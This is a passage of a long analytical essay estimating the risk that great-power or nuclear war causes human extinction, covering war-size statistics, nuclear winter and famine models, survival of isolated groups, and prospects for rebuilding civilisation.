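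Escalation is the most likely reason for the heavy tail. In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) tracked battle deaths year by year within wars from 1946 to 2008. A war could become large by starting with intense fighting, lasting a long time, or escalating, but they could not reproduce the largest wars without escalation. In a given year, a war was about as likely to become ten times deadlier as ten times less deadly. These changes multiply, so a war that kills 1,000 people in its first year and grows tenfold in each of the next two years kills 100,000 in its third.

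Civil wars tended to calm down once they became very large, but wars between states kept a risk of escalating further, although the yearly data include only 18 interstate wars that lasted more than a year. A great-power war that starts small therefore might not stay small.

### From 17 million deaths to eight billion

How far could escalation go? The political scientist Bear Braumoeller fitted a power law to the Correlates of War data and used it to estimate the chance of a war that kills everyone. Under a power law, every tenfold increase in size makes a war rarer by the same factor, however large the war already is. Clauset's fit to the same data shows how the calculation works. For wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths:

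chance that a war kills at least *x* soldiers = (51/95) × (*x*/7,061)^−0.53

Here 51/95 is the share of wars that reached 7,061 deaths. Each tenfold increase in deaths makes wars of that size about 3.4 times rarer. Setting *x* to 8 billion gives a probability of about 1 in 3,000, and Braumoeller's own fit gives about 1 in 3,300. States have started a war roughly every two years, so a century would contain about 50. The chance that at least one of them kills everyone is then 1 − (1 − 1/3,300)^50, or about 1.5 percent.

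The data leave out civilian deaths, so in that respect Braumoeller's figure is a minimum. If one civilian died for every soldier, 4 billion battle deaths would be enough, and the chance over 50 wars would rise to about 2.2 percent. The chance per war is also sensitive to the exponent. Raising Clauset's 0.53 by its standard error of 0.07 lowers the chance to about 1 in 8,000, while reducing it by the same amount raises the chance to about 1 in 1,100.

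A bigger problem is that the calculation extrapolates far beyond any past war. A war that killed everyone would cause more than 100 times as many deaths as the Second World War, even counting civilians. Clare thinks 1.5 percent is too high, because a conventional war on that scale would be extremely difficult logistically and leaders would have overwhelming reasons to stop before everyone was dead.

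### Why the same wars give such different answers

Vasco Grilo, a critic of Clare's earlier estimates, reanalyzed the Correlates of War data and estimated the chance at 6.36 in 100 trillion a year. Grilo took the share of the world's population that died as combatants in each year from 1816 to 2014, kept the worst tenth of years, and fitted more than a hundred kinds of curve to them. The estimate is the median result from the 100 curves that fitted best, and it assumes that as many civilians died as soldiers.

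Many of these curves bend downwards beyond the worst wars on record, so they give gigantic wars a far lower probability than a power law does. Nearly all of the disagreement comes from this bend. When Grilo fitted a power law to the same years, the estimate was about 0.012 percent a year, almost exactly the same as Clare's.

The data can't show whether the curve bends. The worst tenth of the 199 years gives about 20 data points, many of them from the two world wars. In the worst year, combatant deaths equaled 0.15 percent of the world's population. About a hundred of Grilo's curves fitted these points almost perfectly, yet their estimates of the yearly chance of extinction ranged from zero to 15.7 percent.

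The answer therefore depends heavily on how one combines the curves. Most of them give almost no chance of extinction, so the median does too. Clare preferred some kind of average, which gives weight to the possibility that the higher-risk curves are right. Grilo objects that a single extreme curve can dominate a plain average of dozens. Grilo is also right that a power law has to fail somewhere, since it gives some probability to a war that kills 80 billion people, far more than are alive.

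But the median doesn't reflect how bad things would be if most of the curves were wrong. Even a one-in-a-million chance that the power law holds all the way to extinction would contribute a risk about 2,000 times larger than Grilo's estimate. Twenty data points seem too few to justify assuming a lower probability than that.

Clare accepted that the earlier estimates were too high but thought Grilo had overcorrected. Clare mainly objected that new weapons change the distribution of war sizes. The Second World War was so large partly because of machine guns, bombs and armies that could fight across several continents, while about a third of the wars in the data happened before 1900. Nuclear weapons have presumably changed the distribution again. Grilo replied that the share of humanity killed in conflict shows no clear trend over the past 600 years, even though weapons have improved enormously,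 and stressed that the tiny figure was a starting point that could easily be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

We can use Grilo's results to see how much Clare's objection matters. If every war now killed ten times the share of humanity it once would have, a war would be as likely to kill everyone as it once was to kill a tenth of humanity. The table applies the same reasoning to the power law.

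| How much deadlier wars have become | Yearly chance of extinction, power law | Yearly chance of extinction, Grilo's median |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.015% | 0.00000000000636% |
| 10 times | 0.05% | 0.0000035% |
| 100 times | 0.17% | 0.05% |

The two methods differ by a factor of more than two billion assuming no change in weapons, but by a factor of three or four if wars have become a hundred times deadlier. The choice of curve therefore matters much less than what modern weapons would do to people and harvests, and we cannot learn that from data on nineteenth-century wars.

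Clare now puts the chance of an extinction-level war this century at 0.025 to 1 percent. The low end is the sum of five guesses, of about 0.005 percent each, for conventional war, nuclear weapons, biological weapons, AI and weapons not yet invented. It is not based on the record of past wars.

### The situation in late 2026

Williams and colleagues also asked how particular events would change people's forecasts of a nuclear catastrophe. The median participant thought fighting between Russia and NATO would triple the risk, but the median expert gave such fighting only a 5 percent chance. Russia's invasion of Ukraine has killed or wounded an estimated one million people, according to 80,000 Hours, without bringing NATO into the fighting. That may be why, between 2023 and 2025, forecasters halved their estimate of the chance of a US–Russia war.

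A Chinese invasion of Taiwan would only double the risk, but the experts thought it much more likely, at 25 percent by 2030. Taken literally, these figures mean that about half of the experts' 5 percent comes from scenarios in which China invades. The Chinese international relations scholar Yan Xuetong is less worried. Jia reports in *China-U.S. relations in 2035 according to Yan Xuetong* that Yan considers the risk of a war between China and the United States low, even though competition between them may become very intense.

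The experts also gave Iran a 25 percent chance of acquiring nuclear weapons by 2030, and thought the risk would rise by half if it did. Israel and the United States have since bombed Iran's nuclear sites, which damaged the programme but gave Iran's leaders a stronger motive to get a weapon, so it isn't obvious whether the 25 percent estimate should now be higher or lower.

Limits on the largest arsenals have weakened too. New START, the last treaty capping American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, three years after Russia suspended its participation. It had limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads. China never accepted such a cap. The Pentagon estimated that China had a little over 600 warheads in 2024 and expected it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. That would still be far fewer than either the United States or Russia has, but American planners would have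 to deter two large nuclear powers at once, which they never had to do during the Cold War.

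## Could a nuclear war kill everyone?

A nuclear war with today's weapons would almost certainly not kill everyone, although a large one could kill billions. The explosions alone would not come close to killing everyone. An 800-kiloton warhead, a common size on Russian long-range missiles, would kill nearly everyone within about 2.5 kilometres, an area of roughly 20 square kilometres. The world's towns and cities cover about 3.5 million square kilometres, so destroying them all would take some 175,000 such warheads. The nuclear powers have about 12,500 warheads, most of them smaller, and even 175,000 would leave people in the countryside alive.

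To kill everyone, a war would have to do something to the whole planet, and nuclear winter is the main candidate.

### How much soot would reach the stratosphere?

Burning cities give off black soot. If the fires are intense enough, the soot rises into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the clouds. *Public health and nuclear winter* explains that no rain falls there to wash it out and little of the air mixes with the layer below, so the soot stays up for years, spreads around the globe and blocks sunlight. Soot that stays lower usually comes down within days or weeks.

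In 2021 the US Congress ordered a review of the science. The resulting report, the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), traces the consequences from the choice of targets to the effects on society, and finds that uncertainty accumulates at every step. The report includes no original modelling, and fallout was outside its remit.

The amount of soot depends first on how many warheads hit cities, which nobody can measure in advance. In the best-known simulations of a war between Russia and the United States and its allies, 4,400 warheads hit urban targets and put 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. The National Academies committee's largest proposed scenario has 2,000 warheads in total, and the committee wants future studies to use a realistic mix of urban and non-urban targets. If all 2,000 hit cities and produced as much soot per warhead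 as in the simulations, the total would be 68 million tonnes. It would probably be somewhat more, because attackers who choose the densest cities first get the most soot from their first warheads. In 2022 the US government said it did not plan to threaten civilians deliberately, but cities also contain ministries, military factories and command centres that could be targets.

The amount of fuel in those cities is easier to measure. Earlier studies assumed 11 tonnes of combustible material per person in rich countries. In *COMBUST*, Uhl, Cook and colleagues (2025) combined satellite data, property records and building surveys to estimate about 21 tonnes per person in the United States, with a range of 16 to 24. Their co-authors include Alan Robock and Brian Toon, the two scientists most closely associated with nuclear winter research.

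Taken alone, this result would nearly double the estimated soot from an attack on American cities. But 16 of the 21 tonnes are in single-family houses, many of them in suburbs and small towns, while high-rises and skyscrapers account for only about 0.1 tonnes. Uhl and colleagues also counted all the material that could burn, without estimating how much of it would burn in an attack.

How much would burn is one of the biggest uncertainties. A blast wave can blow out flames, but it can also leave smouldering rubble that grows into a larger fire. Researchers don't know how well collapsed buildings burn compared with standing ones, or whether firefighters could help. Only two cities have ever been attacked with nuclear weapons, and a firestorm formed in Hiroshima but not in Nagasaki. The National Academies committee warned that historical fires may be a poor guide, because building materials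 and fire safety standards have changed.

After large forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020, sunlight heated smoke that was already high in the atmosphere, which made it rise further, and it travelled around the world for months. Models of nuclear winter rely on the same mechanism, so measurements of this smoke support them. But those fires produced at most 0.02 million tonnes of soot, and the smallest war that modellers usually simulate produces 250 times as much.

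### The argument with Los Alamos

In that smallest war, India and Pakistan explode 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs over each other's cities. In simulations by Robock, Toon and colleagues, 5 million tonnes of soot enter the upper atmosphere and the Earth cools by 1 to 2 °C for three to ten years. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the same war and found that much less soot reached the stratosphere and that the Earth cooled by zero to 0.5 °C, mostly near the poles.

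Robock's group published a criticism, and Reisner's group replied. They argued largely about whether the simulated city had enough fuel to feed a firestorm, which would carry soot much higher than an ordinary city fire. The answer greatly affects the results. Vasco Grilo, whose analysis of past wars appeared in the last section, found two independent estimates of how much soot reaches the stratosphere for each kiloton exploded over a city, one nearly 70 times the other.

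Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, observes that scientists at universities and civilian agencies mostly expect nuclear war to cause severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons mostly doubt it. The division dates from the 1980s, when the astronomer Carl Sagan argued that even a successful first strike could ruin the attacker's climate. The physicist Edward Teller, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, replied that there were too many uncertainties to know.

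Ross thinks the weapons laboratories have an interest in playing down a danger that makes their weapons look unusable. That may be true, but critics also accuse Robock and Toon of having a motive, because the two men believe fear of nuclear winter helps keep the peace. Neither suspicion helps establish how high soot rises, so it would be more useful to run both groups' models on the same city with the same fuel. The National Academies committee recommended a series of such comparisons.

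The committee did not choose between the two sides. In Ross's summary of the research it reviewed, the studies largely agree that a lot of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the planet substantially, but disagree on whether that much soot would get there. Newer work has not settled this. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026), for instance, studies the aftermath of wars with 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot, but takes those amounts from existing simulations. A United Nations scientific panel should report in 2027.

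### From soot to famine

The most detailed famine estimates come from Lili Xia, Robock, Toon and colleagues, who in 2022 fed simulated climates into models of crops and fisheries. They estimated what would happen if the soot reached the stratosphere. The first five rows of the table are for wars between India and Pakistan, and the last is for a war in which the United States and its allies fight Russia.

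| Soot (million tonnes) | Warheads on cities | Yield of each (kilotons) | Killed by the explosions | Without food by the end of the second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 15 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 15 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 | 50 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 | 100 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 100 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 100 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

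With 5 million tonnes of soot, farmland cools by up to 1.5 °C and the main crops yield 7 percent fewer calories over the first five years. That sounds modest, but it would be a bigger drop than any since records began in 1961. With 150 million tonnes, farmland cools by up to 14.8 °C and crop calories fall by about 90 percent in the third and fourth years. (In the last ice age, the global average temperature was about 5 °C lower than today.)

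The last column depends heavily on how people behave. Xia and colleagues assumed that countries stop trading food, eat their stores in the first year and give people half of the grain they had fed to livestock. Each country then feeds as many people as it can at 1,911 calories a day and gives the rest nothing. The model has 6.7 billion people, the figure for 2010, and about 80 percent of them starve in the worst case.

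Much of the starvation in the smaller wars comes from stopping trade. The team calculated that ending the food trade in 2010 would have left about 5 percent of people unfed even with normal harvests. That is roughly 350 million people, more than the 255 million in the top row, where livestock grain diverted to people makes up some of the loss. With 47 million tonnes of soot, 2.5 billion people could starve, but the world could in principle still feed everybody if countries shared food equally, gave all their feed crops to people and wasted nothing.

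Sharing food would not be enough if the war produced 150 million tonnes of soot. Even on those generous assumptions, each person would get about 1,080 calories a day, slightly less than a body uses at rest.

Xia and colleagues left out several things that would save lives, including hardier crops, greenhouses and food produced without sunlight. They also left out things that would increase deaths, such as shortages of fuel and fertiliser, killing frosts, extra ultraviolet light and radioactive contamination. It isn't obvious which omissions matter more. The calorie threshold is also debatable. Grilo points out that the Central African Republic had a reported food supply of only about 1,730 calories per person per day in 2015, yet malnutrition killed about 0.03 percent of its people that year. A reviewer replied that official figures miss smuggled food, so people there were probably eating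 more.

### Why billions of deaths would still leave survivors

About a billion people would be alive after two years of the worst nuclear winter in the model, if everyone who goes hungry dies along with those killed by the explosions. More would die later, because harvests are lowest in the third and fourth years. But humanity would go extinct only if every remaining group died out, including those in the places best able to feed themselves.

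Australia is the clearest example. Without trade, wheat would supply almost half of its calories. In the simulations, its wheat harvest grows or shrinks only a little, because much of the country is now warmer than ideal for wheat. Grilo calculates from the team's data that Australia's output of major crops and fish would be 24 percent higher than normal in the second year of the worst winter. New Zealand would also suffer less than most countries.

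These countries would also have problems, including refugees from hungrier places. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* looks at what New Zealand could grow under several levels of soot if all its trade stopped, including trade with Australia. New Zealand imports all of its refined fuel, so its farmers might have suitable land and seed but no fuel for their tractors. That could cause a terrible famine, but it seems unlikely to kill everyone there.

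Sharing food unequally makes extinction less likely. If everyone received 1,080 calories a day, everyone would eventually starve, but the same food could keep more than half the population alive on 1,911 calories each. Real societies would almost certainly share unequally, both within countries and between them.

Lethal radiation would not reach everyone either. The most dangerous fallout lands near the explosion within about a day, and it decays quickly. By a common rule of thumb, the dose rate drops tenfold for every sevenfold increase in time since the blast, so it falls to about a hundredth of its one-hour level after two days and about a thousandth after two weeks. Finer particles would spread around the world, as they did after nuclear tests and the Chernobyl accident, and would cause many cancers, but far too few to wipe out a population. A war fought in the northern hemisphere would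 leave much of the southern hemisphere with almost no local fallout.

The survivors would also be far apart. A failed harvest or an epidemic in Tasmania would not necessarily affect people in the highlands of New Guinea, particularly once ships and aircraft had stopped operating.

### Three views of the danger

James Scouras concludes in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* that there is "no credible scenario in which humans do not survive" to repopulate the Earth. He bases this partly on the history of fears that nuclear weapons could end humanity. In 1942, Manhattan Project physicists worried that an atomic bomb might set off a nuclear chain reaction in the atmosphere, until their calculations showed this was virtually impossible. Later the public feared that fallout would poison the whole planet, as in Nevil Shute's 1957 novel *On the Beach*. In the 1970s the fear was that nuclear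 explosions would destroy the ozone layer. Scouras sees nuclear winter as the latest of these fears and thinks few scientists regard it as an extinction threat.

The history suggests that people exaggerate the danger, but it also shows that they are slow to discover what nuclear weapons do. Before the bombing of Japan, scientists did not anticipate how important fallout would be, and the public first heard of nuclear winter in 1983, 38 years after Hiroshima. Another serious effect could still be undiscovered. Scouras also uses "existential" to mean extinction, and accepts that a nuclear war could kill billions and set civilisation back centuries.

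Luisa Rodriguez, who modelled nuclear risks for the research organisation Rethink Priorities in 2019, expected the United States and Russia to aim mainly at each other's nuclear forces. Missile silos are mostly surrounded by crops and grassland, which have far less fuel per square metre than a city. Rodriguez thought attacks on cities were possible but less likely, and would probably involve no more than 20 warheads on each side unless the war escalated further. The central estimate was about 30 million tonnes of smoke, with an 11 percent chance of more than 50 million, which Rodriguez treated as the threshold for a severe nuclear winter.

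The 11 percent estimate is sensitive to how it is calculated. Rodriguez first estimated just under 1 percent, then raised the figure more than tenfold after fixing some formulas and allowing for several bombs on the same large city and for military targets near large populations. Rodriguez also assumed the climate studies were correct, and noted that doubts about them would reduce the expected harm. Clare's figure is about 5 percent.

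Even a severe nuclear winter probably wouldn't kill everyone. Luke Oman, a co-author of Robock's 2007 study of a war producing 150 million tonnes of soot, estimated a 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 chance that such a war would leave nobody alive. If the chance is 1 in 10,000 for every severe winter in Rodriguez's model, a nuclear war between the United States and Russia would have about a 1 in 90,000 chance of causing extinction. Using Clare's 5 percent chance of a severe winter instead gives 1 in 200,000.

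Grilo's estimate is far lower. It multiplies three numbers:

yearly risk of extinction = 1.31% × 4.22% × 0.0001% = 5.53 in 10 billion

The first is the annual chance that someone uses a nuclear weapon in war, which Grilo derived from a Metaculus forecast. The second is the chance that the war then sends at least 84 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere, roughly the amount at which the world could no longer feed everyone even if food were shared perfectly. The third, one in a million, is the chance that such a food shortage leads to human extinction.

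### Is one in a million too low?

The first two numbers together give about a 5 percent chance per century of a war that leaves too little food for everyone alive, which is not especially optimistic. Nearly all of the reassurance comes from the third number, which has a weak basis. Grilo derived it from the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years, which implies a one-in-a-million chance of extinction in an ordinary year. A commenter objected that the calculation needs the chance of extinction during a global famine, which could be completely different. Using the ordinary rate for a famine year means assuming that the famine adds no danger.

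Grilo answered that humans are much safer than a typical mammal in normal times, and would be comparably vulnerable only when food ran short. This is reasonable, but no fossil evidence shows that it gives the right number. It also uses an annual rate for a disaster that would last about ten years. Even if starving humans were exactly as vulnerable as an average mammal, the chance of extinction over the whole winter would be about 1 in 100,000.

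Oman's figures are 10 to 100 times higher than Grilo's. Grilo notes that Oman's figures are for 150 million tonnes of soot, and that the danger at 84 million should be smaller. But Grilo's category includes every war that produces more than 84 million tonnes, so some of the resulting winters would be at least as bad as the one Oman considered.

As with the curves fitted to past wars, a small chance that a low estimate is wrong can matter more than the estimate. If someone is 99 percent sure that Grilo's figure of one in a million is correct, but thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the true figure is 1 in 100, the average is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times Grilo's figure. Grilo replies that something can be hard to model and still be extremely improbable, such as a person growing ten metres tall. But the evidence on height comes from observing billions of people, and no one has observed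 a nuclear winter.

Extinction could become much more likely if a single cause could kill every group of survivors. If 100 isolated groups each had a 90 percent chance of dying out, and their fates were independent, the chance that all of them would die out is about 1 in 38,000. But if there were a 1 percent chance that one cause would kill them all, the risk would be at least 1 in 100. Cold and hunger alone probably wouldn't kill every group, but a large stock of biological weapons released by a state during the war might. Grilo's calculation uses the number of warheads that existed in 2023, but an arms race before the war could add thousands.

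The table keeps Grilo's first two numbers and changes only the third.

| Chance that the food shortage causes extinction | Risk of extinction per year | Risk per century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million (Grilo) | 5.5 in 10 billion | 1 in 18 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5.5 in a billion | 1 in 1.8 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5.5 in 100 million | 1 in 180,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5.5 in 10 million | 1 in 18,000 |
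| 1 in 100 | 5.5 in a million | 1 in 1,800 |

Grilo's preferred figure is about 90 times lower still, because it averages this estimate with the one from past wars. Those wars provide almost no evidence about nuclear winter, so the adjustment seems unjustified. A 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 chance that the shortage causes extinction is easier to defend than 1 in a million, though still largely a guess. That range implies a risk per century of between 1 in 180,000 and 1 in 18,000. Clare's guess for nuclear weapons this century, about 0.005 percent or 1 in 20,000, is near the top of these per-century figures.

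## Would civilisation recover from the worst war?

Even the worst nuclear winter that Xia and colleagues simulated would leave about a billion people alive after two years. If war is still a bigger existential risk than AI, that is mostly because the survivors might later die out, or live on for thousands of years without ever rebuilding.

Few people have studied either possibility for long. Luisa Rodriguez, whose work on nuclear winter appeared in the last section, told 80,000 Hours that the specialists she interviewed when she began her research had plenty of hypotheses but no papers to support them.

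### Would the survivors stay alive?

In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction* (2020), Rodriguez asks whether losing government, industrial farming, water and power would cause the survivors of three hypothetical catastrophes to die out within about a generation. The first catastrophe kills half of humanity but leaves infrastructure and the climate intact. The second kills 90 percent, wrecks infrastructure and causes a nuclear winter, leaving 800 million survivors. The third kills 99.99 percent, perhaps through a war with both nuclear and biological weapons, and leaves 800,000. She judges extinction "exceedingly unlikely" in the first case, "very unlikely" in the second and "fairly unlikely" in the third.

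Survivors would begin by living on what was left in shops, warehouses and grain stores. Four billion people would use up these supplies in a few months to a year, and Rodriguez expects violence and hunger to reduce the population to between 10 and 100 million. If only 800,000 people survived, even the scarcest supplies would in theory last them 50 years, although much of the food would spoil first. Survivors would therefore have time to learn to farm and fish, and many would already know how to farm, because one to two billion people are subsistence farmers today.

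One discouraging historical example is the Franklin expedition, whose more than 100 fit and well-supplied men died in the Arctic, in places where the Inuit lived comfortably, because they didn't know how to hunt there. Rodriguez looked in a popular survival handbook for the knowledge that such expeditions lacked and found nearly all of it. But someone who has read how to find a seal's breathing hole may still be unable to catch a seal, so the existing farmers seem a better reason for optimism than the handbook.

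Very few people need to survive for the population to recover. Rodriguez puts the minimum for a genetically healthy population at 100 to 1,000, and a smaller group would not be certain to die out. About ten million Ashkenazi Jews today descend from some 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago.

Her main argument uses the arithmetic of isolated groups from the last section. If *n* groups have independent fates and each has a chance *p* of dying out, the chance that they all die out is *p*^*n*. The table applies this to her worst case.

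| How 800,000 survivors are divided | Chance that each group dies out | Chance that everyone dies out |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 groups of 100 | 99% | practically zero |
| 800 groups of 1,000 | 99% | 1 in 3,100 |
| 80 groups of 10,000 | 99% | 45% |
| 80 groups of 10,000 | 90% | 1 in 4,600 |
| 8 groups of 100,000 | 80% | 17% |

A group of 100,000 is much less likely to die out than a group of 100. Large groups look more dangerous here only because there are fewer of them. Rodriguez's upper limits on the chance of dying out are 90 percent for groups of 10,000 and 80 percent for groups of 100,000, and both seem very pessimistic.

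The assumption of independence matters more than the exact percentages. Suppose the 80 groups live in eight regions, and all the groups in a region survive or die together. If each region has a 90 percent chance of dying out, the chance of extinction rises from 1 in 4,600 to 43 percent.

Rodriguez accepts that some things would affect everyone, including nuclear winter and the distrust people might feel afterwards. But she expects most droughts, epidemics and fights to stay local. Even nuclear meltdowns caused by a lack of staff would spare large areas, since Australia, for example, has only one reactor. She worries more about everyone ending up in one small habitable region, where a single drought or weapon could kill them all.

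Her third case leaves little margin. She expects later shocks to reduce the 800,000 to tens of thousands, and thinks extinction becomes more likely than not if the original catastrophe leaves somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 people. She says she often spent only an hour or two on a question, and she calls the study a first step. Her conclusion about ordinary nuclear war is much more secure, because something else would have to kill more than 99.9 percent of the billion survivors of the worst simulated winter to leave as few people as her third case.

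### What they would need to rebuild

Recovery requires more than survival, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) points out that it need not recreate today's institutions or technologies. A society that smelts steel with charcoal and gets its electricity from rivers could still be recovering.

Rodriguez wrote about rebuilding in a second study, which she drafted in 2019 and 2020 and published in 2022 with a warning that parts of it were probably wrong. Much of the study draws on *The Knowledge*, a book by Lewis Dartnell about how to restart civilisation from scratch.

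Fuel is the most commonly mentioned obstacle to recovery. Britain industrialised on coal that miners could reach with simple tools, and the most accessible coal and oil are now gone. Rodriguez replies that the North Antelope Rochelle surface mine in the United States produced about 100 million tons of coal in 2018, twice the output of all Britain in 1850. *Climate Change Longtermism* (2023), a supplement to the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, estimates that the world's recoverable fossil fuels contain 1 to 3 trillion tonnes of carbon. Even the lower figure would last about a century at today's rate of burning.

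Coal classed as recoverable can't necessarily be mined with hand tools, and survivors of a war in the Northern Hemisphere might not live near Wyoming's large surface deposits. But Australia, one of the most likely refuges, also has large surface deposits. Charcoal would help too, since it is renewable and burns hotter than coal, but making it in industrial quantities takes a great deal of forest, which might compete with farmland.

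Materials seem less of a problem. Survivors could melt down scrap from abandoned cities, and some salvaged parts would save them generations of work. The first precise metal screw thread took 200 to 300 years of gradual improvement, for example, but anyone who found a good lead screw could use it to cut others. In the 1980s a machinist built a whole metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap. During the Bosnian War, people made floating generators out of car alternators.

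Skills are harder to preserve than objects. People forgot how to make Roman concrete and didn't recover the ability until 1824, even though the Pantheon was still standing. Small populations are especially likely to lose skills, because most pupils turn out slightly worse than their teachers and a small group won't produce an exceptional pupil in every generation. Rodriguez puts her hope in books. She counts about 80,000 of the world's 2.6 million libraries in countries that would probably stay out of a nuclear war and that have very dry regions, where paper can last for centuries. Germ theory and crop rotation are easy enough to learn from a book, but surgery and running a blast furnace are not.

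Rodriguez has become somewhat more pessimistic since writing the draft, mainly because of climate change. Farming began in several parts of the world only after the last ice age ended and the climate stabilised. If people had already warmed the planet severely before the war, farming might be harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures would take hundreds of thousands of years to return to today's levels. The estimate of 1 to 3 trillion tonnes of carbon is reassuring about warming, since some earlier work assumed 5 or even 10 trillion, but it also means there would be less fuel for rebuilding.

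### How long would it take?

Farming arose independently many times, but the industrial revolution happened only once. It may have needed a rare combination of cheap coal, high wages and a culture of invention, or Britain's success may have prevented other societies from industrialising independently. *Civilization Re-Emerging After a Catastrophic Collapse*, a reply to a talk by the researcher Jebari, suggests that others might have done so within a few centuries if the new methods hadn't reached them within decades. Its author calls this very speculative. Some historians think that Rome and Song dynasty China came close to industrialising.

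Rodriguez treats industrialisation as a chance event that can happen in any year once people are farming, and assumes an average wait of 10,000 years. She then estimates how much different factors would speed up or slow down industrialisation the second time, and multiplies these effects together.

| What would be different | Effect on the speed of rebuilding |
|---|---|
| Fewer natural resources, but many leftover goods | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
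| Books and examples to copy | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions, norms and scientific habits | 5 to 10 times |
| Hostility to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |

Together, these factors make rebuilding about 3 to 90 times faster, which shortens the estimated wait from 10,000 years to between 100 and 3,700. If the first industrial revolution was a lucky accident and the average wait is 90,000 years, the range is 1,000 to 33,000 years.

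Most of the speed of recovery in Rodriguez's main estimate comes from institutions and habits, a factor she calls very speculative. Without it, the estimate would be about 1,100 to 18,000 years, and at the slow end people would take longer to industrialise than they did the first time.

She puts the chance of eventual recovery at 97 to 99.99 percent, based on an estimate, from the survival record of the genus *Homo*, of how likely a natural disaster is to wipe out humanity before it reindustrialises. She assumes that people will reindustrialise if nothing natural kills them first, so her figures don't account for the chance that they survive but never do.

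MacAskill's estimate is more useful, although it is only a personal judgement. He puts the chance of recovery at 95 percent or more with today's resources, and below 90 percent if people have used up the easily accessible fossil fuels. In the invented example from the first section, war became the larger risk only once the chance of no recovery passed 15 percent.

### Why Europe and Vietnam may be poor guides

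Rodriguez deliberately starts from a bad case, in which people have gone back to hunting and gathering. Recoveries from actual wars have been much quicker. Stephen Clare points out that Europe rebuilt within a few years of the Second World War, with American aid worth only about 3 percent of the recipients' national income. He also cites the economists Miguel and Roland, who found that by 2002, 27 years after the Vietnam War, American bombing had left no robust effect on poverty, consumption, infrastructure, literacy or population density in the places it hit hardest.

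These cases show that people can replace buildings, roads and machines surprisingly fast. But most Europeans were still alive in 1945, including most of those who knew how to run railways and steelworks. Their fields still produced food, and they could buy what they lacked from the United States, whose factories were undamaged. After a war followed by several failed harvests, the worst-hit countries might not have these advantages.

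The Vietnam study also can't show whether the war made all of Vietnam poorer, because it compares heavily bombed districts with lightly bombed ones in the same country. Miguel and Roland warn that their finding may not apply elsewhere.

Recovery depends heavily on whether some industrial region escapes destruction. If Brazil, Australia or South Africa kept its power stations, universities and ports, it could help rebuild the rest of the world roughly as the United States helped rebuild Europe after 1945, though probably more slowly and less generously. Industry would then spread from a working centre, and Rodriguez's figure of thousands of years would be far too long. Clare expects recovery from even a war 10 to 30 times worse than the Second World War to take decades or centuries, not millennia. That seems right if at least one such region survives, but much too confident if none does.

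### Recovering each time and still running out of chances

A civilisation that regained today's technology would also face today's dangers again. In *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*, Arepo (2025), who writes on the EA Forum under that name, argues that people who study collapse pay too little attention to this. Arepo measures a catastrophe by how far it reduces the chance of "flourishing", defined as humanity living around many stars for much of the time that the universe remains habitable. By this measure, extinction removes the whole chance, so a collapse that removes half of it is half as bad, even if technology eventually recovers.

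To flourish, a civilisation has to get through a dangerous period that starts when it can destroy itself and ends when it can settle other stars. The yearly risk of collapse compounds over this period, as the yearly risk of war does, so the chance of getting through *N* years at a yearly risk of *r* is (1 − *r*)^*N*.

The period began for humanity in 1945. If it lasts 120 years, about 40 remain. With a collapse risk of 0.1 percent a year, the chance of avoiding collapse during those 40 years is 96 percent.

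After a collapse, the survivors' descendants face the full 120 years of danger, and probably longer, because their predecessors have used up the best resources. Arepo compares this to a very tall apple tree. The first civilisation picks the lowest fruit, so the next one needs longer ladders. In the model, each collapse multiplies the length of the dangerous period by a fixed number, which Arepo calls friction. With a friction of 16, the next civilisation faces 1,920 years of danger and has a 15 percent chance of getting through them. By that measure, the collapse is about 85 percent as bad as extinction.

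Arepo's comparison covers only the next attempt, but if that one also collapsed there could be a third and a fourth. The table includes these later attempts, and is based on the assumptions that the danger period lasts 120 years and that survivors always regain the technology of 1945.

| Yearly risk of collapse | Friction of 1.4 | Friction of 4 | Friction of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | less than 0.1% as bad as extinction | 32% | 85% |
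| 0.3% | 7% | 74% | over 99% |
| 1.6% | 84% | over 99% | over 99% |

So a collapse that people always recover from could be almost harmless in the long run or nearly as bad as extinction, depending on two numbers. The bottom row is the least plausible. Arepo gets 1.6 percent from Cold War near misses such as the Cuban missile crisis, but that figure is closer to the chance of any nuclear war than of one that ends civilisation. The forecasts discussed earlier, of 0.05 to 0.25 percent a year for a nuclear war that kills ten million people, fit the top two rows better.

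Friction is much harder to estimate, and Arepo doubts that anyone can do so even to within a factor of ten. Metals corrode, and Arepo thinks most of today's refined metal could be thinly scattered within about 500 years. If each round of recycling loses 5 percent of the metal, about half is gone after 13 rounds. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) models a similar pattern, in which civilisations collapse, lie dormant and then restart with only part of their original resources.

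Rodriguez and the researcher Carl Shulman have suggested, by contrast, that scrap and other leftovers could make development as easy for the next civilisation as it was for ours, or easier. They may well be right about the first recovery, if it comes within a century or two. Arepo replies that this benefit comes only once, an argument that looks stronger for a third or fourth civilisation. Rodriguez also doubts there would be enough resources to rebuild many times.

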